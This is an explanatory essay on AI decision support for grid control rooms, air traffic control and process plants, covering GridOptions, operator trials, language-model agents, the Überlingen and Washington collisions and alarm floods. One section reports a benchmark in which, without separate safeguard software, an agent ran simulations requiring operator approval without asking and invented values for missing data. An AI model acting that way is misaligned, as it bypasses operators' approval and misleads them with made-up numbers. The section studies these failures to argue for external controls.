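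*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) makes an exact search practical by treating consecutive hours with the same grid arrangement as one block. There are only 2,048 ways to divide 24 hours into four or fewer blocks. On data from a highly congested day in the Dutch grid, the program found every best trade-off in under three minutes, once the line loadings had been calculated. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate plans, missed some that needed little switching and caused no overloads. The paper does not compare its method with GridOptions, but GridOptions' random sampling does not guarantee finding every good plan either, and operators cannot tell from a table of plans that a better one is missing.

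Groeneveld and colleagues also warn that a plan with no overloads in the DC approximation may still have problems with voltage, stability or protective relays. GridOptions recalculates its final plans more fully, but it chooses them by line loading and simplicity, and its developers list voltage and stability as future additions. The German research project *InnOpTEM* found that operators would still have to check optimised switching plans extensively, including for shifts of power into lower-voltage networks, which happened in California in 2011.

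The developers want the tool to improve security and also to make room for maintenance and new customers. If a plan reduces a line's loading from 105 per cent to 90, TenneT could keep the freed capacity as operating margin or use it to connect another solar park. With the extra park connected, the line would be safe only if operators opened the right couplers on every sunny day.

### Hypervision

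GridOptions adds another screen to control rooms that already have many. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at TenneT, describes operators searching through large amounts of data in scattered systems while their safety margins shrink. Several European grid operators and research institutes are working on an alternative called hypervision. A single interface would gather the data from all the separate tools, filter out what is irrelevant at that moment, recommend actions and let the operator refine them in an exchange with the software. It would also track each person's progress on each task. Koster notes that this is far beyond what is currently feasible in daily operations.

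Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, worked out part of it for congestion. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, they asked operators to think aloud as they worked, and found that decisions depended heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. Their design therefore has three modes:

- On the day before, there is plenty of time but forecasts differ, so the operator and the software prepare sets of plans for different kinds of weather.
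- During the day, they build a plan in stages, which the operator can carry out as the forecast becomes more certain.
- After an unexpected outage, the operator restricts the search to one region and sets a deadline, such as five minutes, and the software looks for a plan that would withstand a further failure.

The researchers do not report testing the design. An answer within five minutes would have been in time for FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who had 26 minutes between losing their first and second lines. It would have been too late in 2011, when the transformers at Coachella Valley disconnected within 40 seconds.

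A shared screen could also have helped FirstEnergy by showing everyone in the room the reports from several callers. But Koster counts a reduced need for cross-checking as a benefit of hypervision, and cross-checking is how operators discover that a display is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators could have discovered this from their paper charts. If one interface replaced all the others, a fault in its filter would affect everyone who used it, and they would have fewer independent sources to check it against.

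### Trials with grid operators

Early evidence on how operators use AI advice was very thin. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a neural network that recommends ways to prevent violations found by contingency analysis. The researchers planned to measure mental workload through variations in the participant's heartbeat, and to record how long each solution took, how much it changed the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits. They added a trust questionnaire and an interview. These measures are careful, particularly given that a contingency rarely has a single correct solution. But the researchers reported on only one pilot participant, which is enough to reveal problems such as a confusing screen but not to show whether operators in general do better with the tool.

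Three years later, a larger study by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Four completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, two needed more help, and none failed. The researchers then chose two operators for their excellent results and one who had done less well, gave them a few broader tasks, recorded how they worked and asked them to rate the tool.

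| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Whether they could complete the tasks, with or without help |
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 | Whether they went through the screens as the designers expected |
| Consistency | 99.3 | 3 | Whether they all worked in the same way |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 | How demanding they found the work |
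| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | How easy they found the tool to use |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Their confidence in AI tools and willingness to use them |

These results are good evidence that TenneT's operators can use the tool. They are weaker evidence that it improves decisions, because the study had no comparison with operators working without it, and people from the company that built the tool led the evaluation. A workload score of zero, the lowest possible, suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool would perform under pressure. The researchers accept that stress could change the results and point out that the test included no situations where the AI offered a less than ideal solution.

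The trust score is lower than the others because the operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, though they were positive about the tools' potential.

### How language-model agents use a grid solver

A newer kind of adviser answers questions in ordinary language using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model can write fluently about power grids, but it can also invent numbers and make arithmetic mistakes. Developers therefore let it choose which calculation to run and have a conventional grid solver do the calculation. A language model that can run other programs, read their results and decide what to do next is called an agent.

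*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how this could work at RTE, the French grid operator. An engineer asks, for example, what would happen if a certain line tripped. A planning agent breaks the request into steps and shows them to the engineer for approval. Other agents then load the grid model, define the outage, run the solver and collect the results, and the language model writes a summary. The software keeps the state of the grid model between steps, since an engineer may change the model several times in one study. It can also export the study as an ordinary program, so colleagues can check and repeat it.

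A contingency analysis of a large grid can produce more results than a language model can process at once. RTE's software therefore uses fixed rules to remove limit violations it treats as unimportant, and provides the rest of the detail on request. This makes the summary easier to read, but an engineer who doesn't know a result exists has little reason to ask for it. The Imperial Irrigation District's warning in 2011 was also available to anyone who opened the right page. In preliminary tests on standard test grids and full-size RTE grids, an agent completed a multi-step contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet plan to measure its performance and run user studies.

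### An agent on a model of the Greek grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) reports error rates for an agent meant for control rooms. The agent is a language model connected to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A digital twin is a model of a particular system that engineers keep up to date with measurements and use to make decisions about that system. The agent had nine tools for retrieving data, simulating the grid and running forecasts.

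The researchers wrote 118 test requests. Some were ordinary, such as finding the peak demand on a given day or the number of limit violations at a given hour. Others asked for data that did not exist or tried to manipulate the agent. They ran each request five times, for 590 runs. In the 310 runs with ordinary requests, the agent chose the right tool and settings 96.5 per cent of the time. Across all 590 runs, it completed 93.7 per cent of the tasks. Five answers were too ambiguous for automatic scoring, and the other failures were as follows.

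| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong data source, date, hour or number of items | 11 |
| Answer to a multi-step request listed the wrong items | 7 |
| Model refused or went off topic when someone tried to manipulate it | 5 |
| Proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request named two | 3 |
| Reported that data was missing without looking for it | 3 |
| Gave a reply that the software could not interpret | 3 |

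The 11 wrong choices of data or settings are the most worrying for a control room. In one case the agent retrieved the generation forecast instead of the demand forecast, and in another it gave solar power instead of wind. Three times it simulated the wrong hour. Each answer contained a real number with the right unit, so the number itself might not have looked wrong. The answer also named its source, and an operator who read that line could have caught the mistake. At the benchmark's error rate, an operator who asked 40 such questions in a shift would get one or two answers of this kind.

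Separate software between the model and the digital twin enforced four safeguards. It ran only tools on an approved list, limited the number of steps, required an operator's approval before certain simulations and forecasts, and inserted every number in an answer directly from the solver's results or the calculation's settings. The safeguards held in all 590 runs, including those with attempts at manipulation, and in another study of 1,416 runs with four language models. They added at most 16 milliseconds to answers that typically took about two seconds.

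When the researchers removed this software, the same model ran all 45 tasks that needed approval without asking for it. The results supported the numbers in only 39 per cent of its answers, and in 30 runs it invented values when asked about missing data. This is a strong argument for putting such limits in separate software rather than relying on instructions to the model.

The safeguards guarantee where a number came from, but not that the calculation matches the real grid. For its simulations, the digital twin divides the total measured demand equally among 20 points in the network. Real demand is unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the solver can work correctly and still produce line flows that differ from the real ones, and every number will pass the check. The twin also models only steady conditions, so it would not have shown the oscillations in Spain.

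No operators took part in the evaluation. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control room simulation to compare work with and without the assistant and record whether operators notice when it has used the wrong source.

### Whether accepting good advice requires understanding it

An operator might choose a GridOptions plan because its row has the least red, without working out why it relieves the overloaded line. If the day goes as forecast, the result is the same either way. But if something unexpected happens, such as a line tripping while a substation is split, an operator who knows why the coupler is open can judge whether closing it would help, while one who doesn't has to work that out as the lines heat up.

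There is a reasonable case against demanding full understanding. Operators already rely on state estimators without repeating their calculations, and software that tests the loss of each grid component in turn may produce a safer plan than one an operator devises and fully understands. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues also argue that GridOptions encourages operators to use their judgement because it shows evidence for and against several plans instead of asking them to accept or reject one. This seems plausible, but their evaluation did not test it.

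Asking operators to predict what the grid will do next would be a direct test of whether they understand it. A researcher could pause a simulator after an operator has chosen a plan, hide the screens, and ask which line will carry the most load after the switching and what would happen if another line then tripped. Some questions should cover combinations that the tool did not display, because otherwise operators could answer by remembering the table. The GridOptions evaluation included no such questions. Wenskovitch and colleagues used a questionnaire that asked participants whether they found the tool understandable, which measures confidence in the tool rather than knowledge of the grid.

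Another test is whether operators can spot wrong advice. Research outside the power industry offers methods for this. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI gave the best suggestion in five of eight trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one, without telling participants how accurate it was. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), on drone security, recorded each person's decision before and after they saw the AI's explanation, which made it possible to count how often people abandoned a correct judgement for incorrect advice.

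An acceptance rate alone can be misleading. Suppose two operators each receive 20 recommendations, of which 16 are good and four are bad. One accepts all 20 and is right 16 times. The second accepts 14 of the good ones, rejects the other six recommendations, and is right 18 times. The first operator has the higher acceptance rate, although the second makes better decisions.

In grid tests, the planted errors should resemble real ones. A plan could rely on a map that still shows a tripped line in service, as the regional coordinator's map did in 2003. The table would show low loadings, and an operator would reject the plan only after comparing the table with another source or noticing that the flows made no sense. Neither the GridOptions evaluation nor the agent benchmark tested whether operators can catch such errors, though Mylonas and colleagues intend to.

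Researchers could also take the tool away from operators who have used it for months and compare them with colleagues who never had it. If the former users solve problems more slowly, they have probably lost some skill, and if they do better, the tool has probably taught them something. In the 2025 trial, some of TenneT's operators skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to change. They had learned the plans, but the trial did not show whether they knew when those plans would stop working. In its *Future Operator Console* project, the British grid operator NESO plans to have control room engineers compare new displays, which give no AI advice, with current practice on accuracy and speed. The same design would suit tests of an AI adviser.

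Firm results are hard to get because there are so few qualified operators. If each of TenneT's eight operators faced one planted error and all of them caught it, the result would still be statistically compatible with a long-run miss rate of almost a third. Giving each operator ten errors would provide more data, but they would soon learn to expect bad advice, whereas in a working control room they might see months of good advice first and be much less likely to check.

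## Air traffic control: conflict alerts and AI models of the airspace

Air traffic controllers watch aircraft on radar and keep them apart by radioing instructions to pilots. The aircraft move fast and cannot stop while someone works out a problem. Perrow nonetheless thought air traffic control had become less complex and less tightly coupled over time, which makes it the most favourable case for the optimists.

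### How the airways became easier to follow

Perrow attributed the looser coupling to separation rules and narrow routes, which became feasible only as equipment improved. Routes make possible collisions easier to track. Twenty aircraft flying freely form 190 pairs that could collide. If controllers put them on four routes with five aircraft each, only 40 pairs share a route, and the controller knows in advance where the other pairs could collide, because the routes cross at fixed points.

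Separation rules give controllers time to act. If two aircraft on the same route must stay 5 nautical miles apart and the one behind is 60 knots faster, the controller has five minutes before it catches up. Controllers can also have arriving aircraft circle, or hold departures on the ground, until there is room.

Transponders, which answer radar signals with an aircraft's identity and altitude, gave controllers a more complete picture of the airspace. Before them, controllers had to ask pilots for their altitude and remember the answer. Regulators also closed the airspace around busy airports to aircraft that lacked the required equipment or permission, so fewer unknown aircraft could stray into an airliner's path.

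Most of these changes reduced the number of possible interactions, and only the transponder helped controllers understand the ones that happened. Reducing interactions also required better information, since nobody could have kept aircraft in narrow lanes without good radar and navigation. But the history supports using better information to simplify a system more clearly than it supports using it to understand a complicated one.

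### A warning for the controller and a warning for the crew

Two kinds of automatic warning cover the cases that routes and rules miss. The first, on the ground, is the short-term conflict alert. It takes the radar tracks of two aircraft and projects them forward, usually in straight lines. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, they will be closest after a time t, at a distance d:

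t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + v t|

Suppose one aircraft is 6 nautical miles west of a crossing point, flying east, and another is 7 miles south of it, flying north, both at 450 knots. The formulas give a closest approach of about 0.7 miles in 52 seconds. If the aircraft will also be too close in altitude, the alert sounds. Because the formulas assume that both aircraft will keep flying straight, one that is about to turn may trigger a false alarm or fail to trigger a necessary one. American systems therefore run three calculations side by side: one looks for conflicts between straight paths, one allows for manoeuvres and one responds to aircraft that are already close.

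The second warning comes from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on board the aircraft. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each by the closing speed to calculate the time left before they meet. It first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the full system, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS gives only vertical instructions because it cannot measure the direction of other aircraft precisely.

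TCAS needs no ground radar or controller, so it can still work when both have failed. Collisions are too rare for analysts to measure its benefit by counting them, so they replay recorded encounters in simulation with and without the system. The estimated reduction in collision risk is generally between three-fold and five-fold. These estimates depend on other aircraft reporting their altitude correctly and on crews following the system's instructions.

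### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying mostly Russian schoolchildren to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had working TCAS. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

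One controller was working at two workstations while his colleague rested, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, which was running in a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know this alert was off. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

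The telephone lines were also out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert had warned them of the conflict, tried repeatedly to call Zurich but couldn't get through. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller was struggling with the same telephones to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus at another airport.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: traffic nearby | TCAS: traffic nearby |
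| 43 | Controller: descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb. Crew begins to descend | TCAS: descend. Crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats: descend | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent; the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS: increase climb | Still descending |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction, and the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The controller had also told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

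The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would have put about 1,100 feet between them, slightly more than the vertical spacing that European rules had required since regulators halved it in January. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS instructions would probably have prevented the collision alone, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft but could not send them to the controller, so he ordered the Tupolev into the path of an aircraft that he believed was flying level.

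This is a nearly pure example of a safety device creating a new interaction, but it could have been foreseen. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after a controller's instruction and TCAS conflicted in the same way, and about 100 people were injured. The BFU found that international and national rules on whether to obey the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to the controller, while other guidance gave priority to TCAS.

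The main remedies were a rule and a software change. From 2003, international procedures required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. Engineers had designed the earlier version of TCAS on the assumption that crews would cooperate more than they did. A later version was better at detecting when one aircraft was not moving as instructed, and at reversing its advice to the crew that was complying.

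### Washington, 29 January 2025

At about 20:48 that evening, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional airliner landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the causes included placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and relying too much on pilots to keep clear of traffic by eye.

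The routes here did not keep the traffic apart, though Perrow had credited separate routes with loosening the system. The helicopter route ran along the Potomac with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. An airliner approaching runway 33 would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at that height over the eastern bank, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter were farther out over the river. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, said it had not specifically designed helicopter routes to provide separation.

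Controllers relied on visual separation instead, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, then 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot answered almost immediately that he had it in sight. Through night-vision goggles the airliner was one point of light among several, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong one. Interference had also removed the word "circling" from the controller's message. That word might have told him that the airliner would come from his left. Only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from the south used the runway it was circling to.

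### What the alert told the controller

The conflict alert worked. According to an NTSB (2026) presentation, it began 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. It sounded in the tower, flashed "CA" beside both aircraft on the radar display and listed them as a pair. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter and responded about six seconds later.

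The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of that instruction. The instructor pilot again said that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The controller never warned the airliner's crew about the helicopter.

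The alert looked and sounded the same whichever of the three calculations had triggered it, so the controller had to work out how serious it was himself. Alerts were common at the airport. In the 30 minutes before the collision, they were audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. The NTSB cites an analysis of 607 alerts at 22 American facilities, in which controllers near airports did not respond to 44 per cent. In 67 per cent of the cases where they did act, they had done so before the alert went off. If both figures apply to the same alerts, then out of every 100, 44 got no response, about 38 concerned conflicts the controller was already resolving, and about 18 prompted something new. The first two groups make up about 82 per cent, which fits the estimate that 81 to 87 per cent are nuisance alerts.

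It was therefore reasonable, given the odds, to treat an alert as probably unimportant and to trust a crew that had twice reported the traffic in sight. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) notes that visual separation had repeatedly worked as expected, which made it harder for controllers to notice when it wasn't working. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who had no alarms and took that as good news, the Washington controller had an alarm, but it sounded like all the others.

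He was also overloaded. He was handling helicopters and airliners together, a job the tower could have divided between two people. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. His assistant was writing notes about helicopters when the alert sounded. The supervisor, who had been working for more than four hours, did not remember hearing it.

Even a perfect response would have left little time. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and manoeuvre. If the controller had begun a full warning when he first spoke, 20 seconds before the collision, and taken five seconds to say it, there would have been 2.5 seconds to spare. But following a direct order to climb or turn takes less time than searching for another aircraft, and the NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have averted the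 collision.

### Wrong altitudes and missing instructions

The helicopter was at 278 feet when it hit the airliner, 78 feet above its route's limit. Its crew probably believed they were below the limit, because their altimeters were reading about 100 feet low. The altimeters were working, but several permitted errors had added up. Barometric altimeters infer height from air pressure, which the helicopter's rotor disturbs, and external fuel-tank supports add to the error.

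Nobody had compared those tolerances with the design of the route, whose 75-foot margin was smaller than the altitude error an airworthy helicopter could have. The transponder also transmitted the altitude from the instructor's altimeter, so controllers' screens and the airliner's TCAS would have received the same underestimate, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. It never issued a resolution advisory because the system blocks them below 900 feet during descent. Engineers set this limit when TCAS could not tell whether another aircraft was on the ground, so aircraft waiting to take off triggered false resolution advisories in those landing. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is in the air, but nobody had changed the limit. Many of the airline's pilots did not know what the limit was.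 They had also learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and the crew could hear the controller approving visual separation, which would have been reassuring.

Investigators simulated other equipment with the actual flight paths.

| Seconds before collision | Warning | Actual or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Spoken alert to the airliner: traffic ahead, low, three miles | Simulated |
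| 48 | Alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets, which they probably weren't watching | Simulated |
| 35 | Second spoken alert to the airliner: traffic ahead, low, two miles | Simulated |
| About 27 | Traffic advisory from ACAS X, the successor to TCAS | Simulated |
| 26 | Conflict alert to the controller | Actual |
| 19 | TCAS traffic advisory to the airliner | Actual |

The spoken alerts, from a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast, would have told the airliner's crew where to look and given them 40 more seconds to do it. This is strong evidence for better tools, although the crew were busy and the helicopter was hard to see against the city lights until about ten seconds before impact.

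### Records that nobody was watching

Using data differently in the months before the accident might have prevented it. Between October 2021 and December 2024, one FAA system recorded airplanes and helicopters near the airport passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. Another held radar tracks showing 348 encounters within 500 feet between 2018 and February 2025. Of 523 helicopter flights on the relevant part of the route, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

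The FAA had not used the radar data to track close encounters or helicopter altitudes, and its officials later acknowledged missing the signs. The Army did not request FAA data, and the airline had no access to the records of close encounters. A program that plotted these encounters on a map could have shown the danger without predicting any particular accident, and officials would have had months to move the route. The FAA removed that section of the route in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

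For at least ten years, the regional radar centre had also had a tool for scheduling when arriving aircraft would reach a given point. Its controllers had been trained to use it, but nobody ever switched it on. After the accident, the FAA found that arriving aircraft were less than the agreed four miles apart about 40 per cent of the time. The controller had moved the airliner to runway 33 to make room for departures between arrivals on the main runway. Staff had asked for a lower arrival rate in 2023, but the request went no further because, according to one manager, it was "too political". Better information would have helped only if the FAA had been willing to accept fewer flights.

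### ACAS X and its precomputed advice

TCAS follows hand-written rules, while ACAS X relies on probabilistic models that the NTSB describes as based on machine learning. Engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, then compute in advance which advisory has the least bad expected outcome in each of a very large number of situations. The aircraft looks up the answer in flight with almost no delay. ACAS X also uses broadcast positions, which it checks against transponder replies to guard against false broadcasts.

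In simulations of real-world encounters, FAA studies found that the version for airliners improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and produced 65 per cent fewer alerts overall. If 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without any system and 250 with TCAS, for example, a 20 per cent improvement might mean 200 with the airliner version. The reduction in alerts may matter as much, since pilots who receive fewer needless instructions have less reason to doubt the next one.

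In the Washington simulations, ACAS X gave an earlier traffic advisory but no instruction to climb, because it has the same altitude limit as TCAS. When investigators changed the software to allow instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. A version for helicopters, still in development, cut the risk by more than half with the limits unchanged. Lowering the limit helped more than the better algorithm in this case, but it would also bring back some false instructions near the ground, and the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it would be safe. The standard for the airliner version was complete in 2018, but no airline was using that version when the report came out in January 2026. European regulators did not accept it until 2025, and the United States does not require airlines to replace TCAS.

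### Project Bluebird

TCAS and ACAS X act in the last minute before a possible collision. Project Bluebird is working on AI agents that would act earlier, doing the controller's task of giving aircraft headings, speeds and altitudes that keep them well apart. The project is a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

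The project has built a digital twin of the airspace that London's area control centre manages, where aircraft fly between airports. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), the twin combines radar data, flight plans, weather, the division of the airspace into sectors, and the procedures controllers use to hand aircraft to each other. A learned model constrained by physics predicts how each aircraft will perform. It gives a range of possible flight paths because a controller doesn't know an aircraft's exact weight or how hard its crew will make it climb.

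An invented example shows why the range matters. An aircraft climbing from 20,000 feet will cross the path of another, level at 30,000 feet, in four minutes. At the expected climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute, it will be at 28,000 feet, safely below the other. But if the climb rate typically varies by 300 feet a minute, its altitude at the crossing could easily differ by 1,200 feet, giving about a 20 per cent chance that the two will be less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. A single predicted path would show no conflict, but a probabilistic prediction would give the controller a reason to stop the climb at 28,000 feet.

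*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) reports that the researchers assess their agents with a framework modelled on NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. The twin therefore reproduces the artificial airspaces used in that course as well as the real one. People also take part in exercises on the simulator, so experienced staff can judge an agent's competence as well as count how often aircraft came too close.

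A training course is a sensible place to start testing, because it already defines good control. But it may be a less reliable test for software than for people. Examiners can set only a sample of situations, and they rely on trainees who pass to use ordinary judgement in the rest, for example by wondering why the telephones have gone quiet. An agent could pass the same exercises without that judgement.

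The project also aims to run what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data and decides what it would do, while human controllers go on directing the aircraft. This poses no risk to the traffic, but pilots never carry out the agent's instructions. If the agent would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turned it right, the agent's next decision starts from the controller's choice. The trial therefore tests single decisions better than long sequences. The digital twin can test long sequences, but its simulated pilots make only the errors their designers built in when they read back and follow instructions. The Überlingen and Washington collisions both depended on what people heard, failed to hear or chose to disobey, so a useful twin would need to include lost radio messages, failed alerts and crews who follow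 someone else's advice instead of the agent's.

Controllers already have less ambitious help. Since 2011 NATS has used iFACTS, a tool that predicts aircraft paths and shows possible conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead. This gives controllers time to question a prediction, which a 26-second alert does not. The pressure for more ambitious tools comes from limits on capacity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* cites projected traffic growth of 2 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent in a decade, and identifies controllers' ability to monitor the airspace as the main limit on how much traffic Europe can handle. If a tool eased their workload, controllers could spend more time on each aircraft, or managers could assign them more aircraft.

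### Whether controllers accept a machine's solution

An agent that advises controllers will sometimes propose a solution they would not have chosen. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested the effect in a simulator with 16 professional controllers, who first solved a set of conflicts by hand. Later they saw disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice they believed came from a computer. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different but workable one.

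Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. All the advice was sound and came from people, so an unfamiliar style was enough to lower acceptance. The controllers also rejected some of their own solutions. They may have distrusted the supposed source, or they may not have solved the same problem the same way twice. The second explanation would limit how closely any tool could match them.

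Developers could respond by building tools that imitate each controller. Controllers would accept the advice faster, which matters when they have only seconds, and would probably understand it more easily, since they already know the reasoning behind a familiar manoeuvre. But the tool would share the controller's blind spots. Controllers at the Washington tower routinely approved visual separation, and a tool trained on their past decisions would have learned to approve it too. The most valuable advice that night would have been to refuse the request and turn the helicopter away, but that advice would also have been the hardest to accept because it went against the tower's habits.

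## Alarm floods in process plants, and AI support tested on simulators

Operators in a refinery or chemical plant can get hundreds of alarms in a few minutes, because one disturbance pushes connected temperatures, pressures and levels past their limits one after another, and each has its own alarm. Under the industry standard ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator is a flood. Developers hope that AI can reduce a flood to the few facts an operator needs.

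### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

That Sunday morning, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales. Staff shut most of them down but kept the catalytic cracker running, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. About five hours later, vapour escaping from the cracker exploded and injured 26 people.

The trouble centred on a column that separates butane from petrol. A valve on its outlet had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, the reverse of the false signal at Three Mile Island. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave by its normal route, so the pressure rose until relief valves sent the contents towards the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. The company had changed how it emptied the drum that catches liquid on the way to the flare, without assessing the consequences. The drum overfilled,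 liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe, and the pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms equally, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and respond to an alarm. Priorities did not help them choose, because the plant's designers had given high priority to 87 per cent of its 2,040 alarms.

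HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failings that operators tried to get the cracker back to normal running when they should have shut it down. It also found that the screens gave no overview of the process. Operators could look at individual vessels, but no display compared what was entering that part of the plant with what was leaving it.

This comparison needs only arithmetic. If meters showed 100 tonnes an hour entering and 60 leaving, the other 40 would have to be collecting somewhere, whatever the valve indicator showed, and after half an hour 20 tonnes would have built up. The operators had hours to notice the buildup, far longer than the 11 minutes of the 2011 blackout, but dealing with alarms took up much of their attention.

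### Grouping alarms and spotting unusual readings

Software that groups alarms usually starts from the plant's log of past alarms. One common method measures how often two alarms sound together:

J = (minutes in which both sounded) / (minutes in which either sounded)

If a low-flow alarm sounded in 50 different minutes over a year, a high-temperature alarm in 45, and both in 40 of those minutes, J is 40/55, or 0.73. The program groups alarms with a high J, so the operator sees a single entry, such as "loss of cooling, 12 alarms", instead of 12.

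The log records which alarms sound together, but not which problem caused the others. The first alarm in a group may not identify the cause, because a pressure alarm with a tight limit may sound before the alarm for the temperature rise that caused it. Grouping can also hide urgent alarms. At Milford Haven, high pressure in the column led to a high level in the flare drum, so a program could have correctly grouped the drum alarm under the column pressure alarm. But the drum needed its own response, and an operator who didn't open the group would not have known.

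Anomaly detection uses the measurements instead of the alarms. Engineers fit a model to months of data from normal operation so that it predicts each reading from the others. If the model normally predicts a reactor's temperature to within about 2 degrees, the program can flag a reading 7 degrees above the prediction while the temperature is still below its alarm limit. This could give an operator extra minutes to respond when a single fault develops in a steady plant. It is less useful after a thunderstorm has shut down half the refinery, because almost every reading then differs from normal operation.

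### How software proposes a cause, and how it can mislead

Finding the cause requires some knowledge of how the plant works. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe a system built on an influence diagram, a network that links possible faults, measurements and actions by probabilities. Their engineers derived it from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations. The program calculates the expected value of each action *a*:

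EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here P(h | e) is the probability of fault h given evidence e, and U(a, h) is how good the result would be if the operator took action a and the fault was h.

In an invented example, pressure is falling in a methanol tank, where nitrogen fills the space above the liquid to keep air out. The program assigns an 80 per cent probability to a failed pressure controller and 20 per cent to a failed nitrogen supply. Opening the nitrogen valve by hand scores 100 if the controller has failed and 0 if the supply has. Switching to the backup supply scores 30 if the controller has failed and 90 if the supply has. The expected score is 80 for opening the valve and 42 for switching to the backup, so the program recommends opening the valve.

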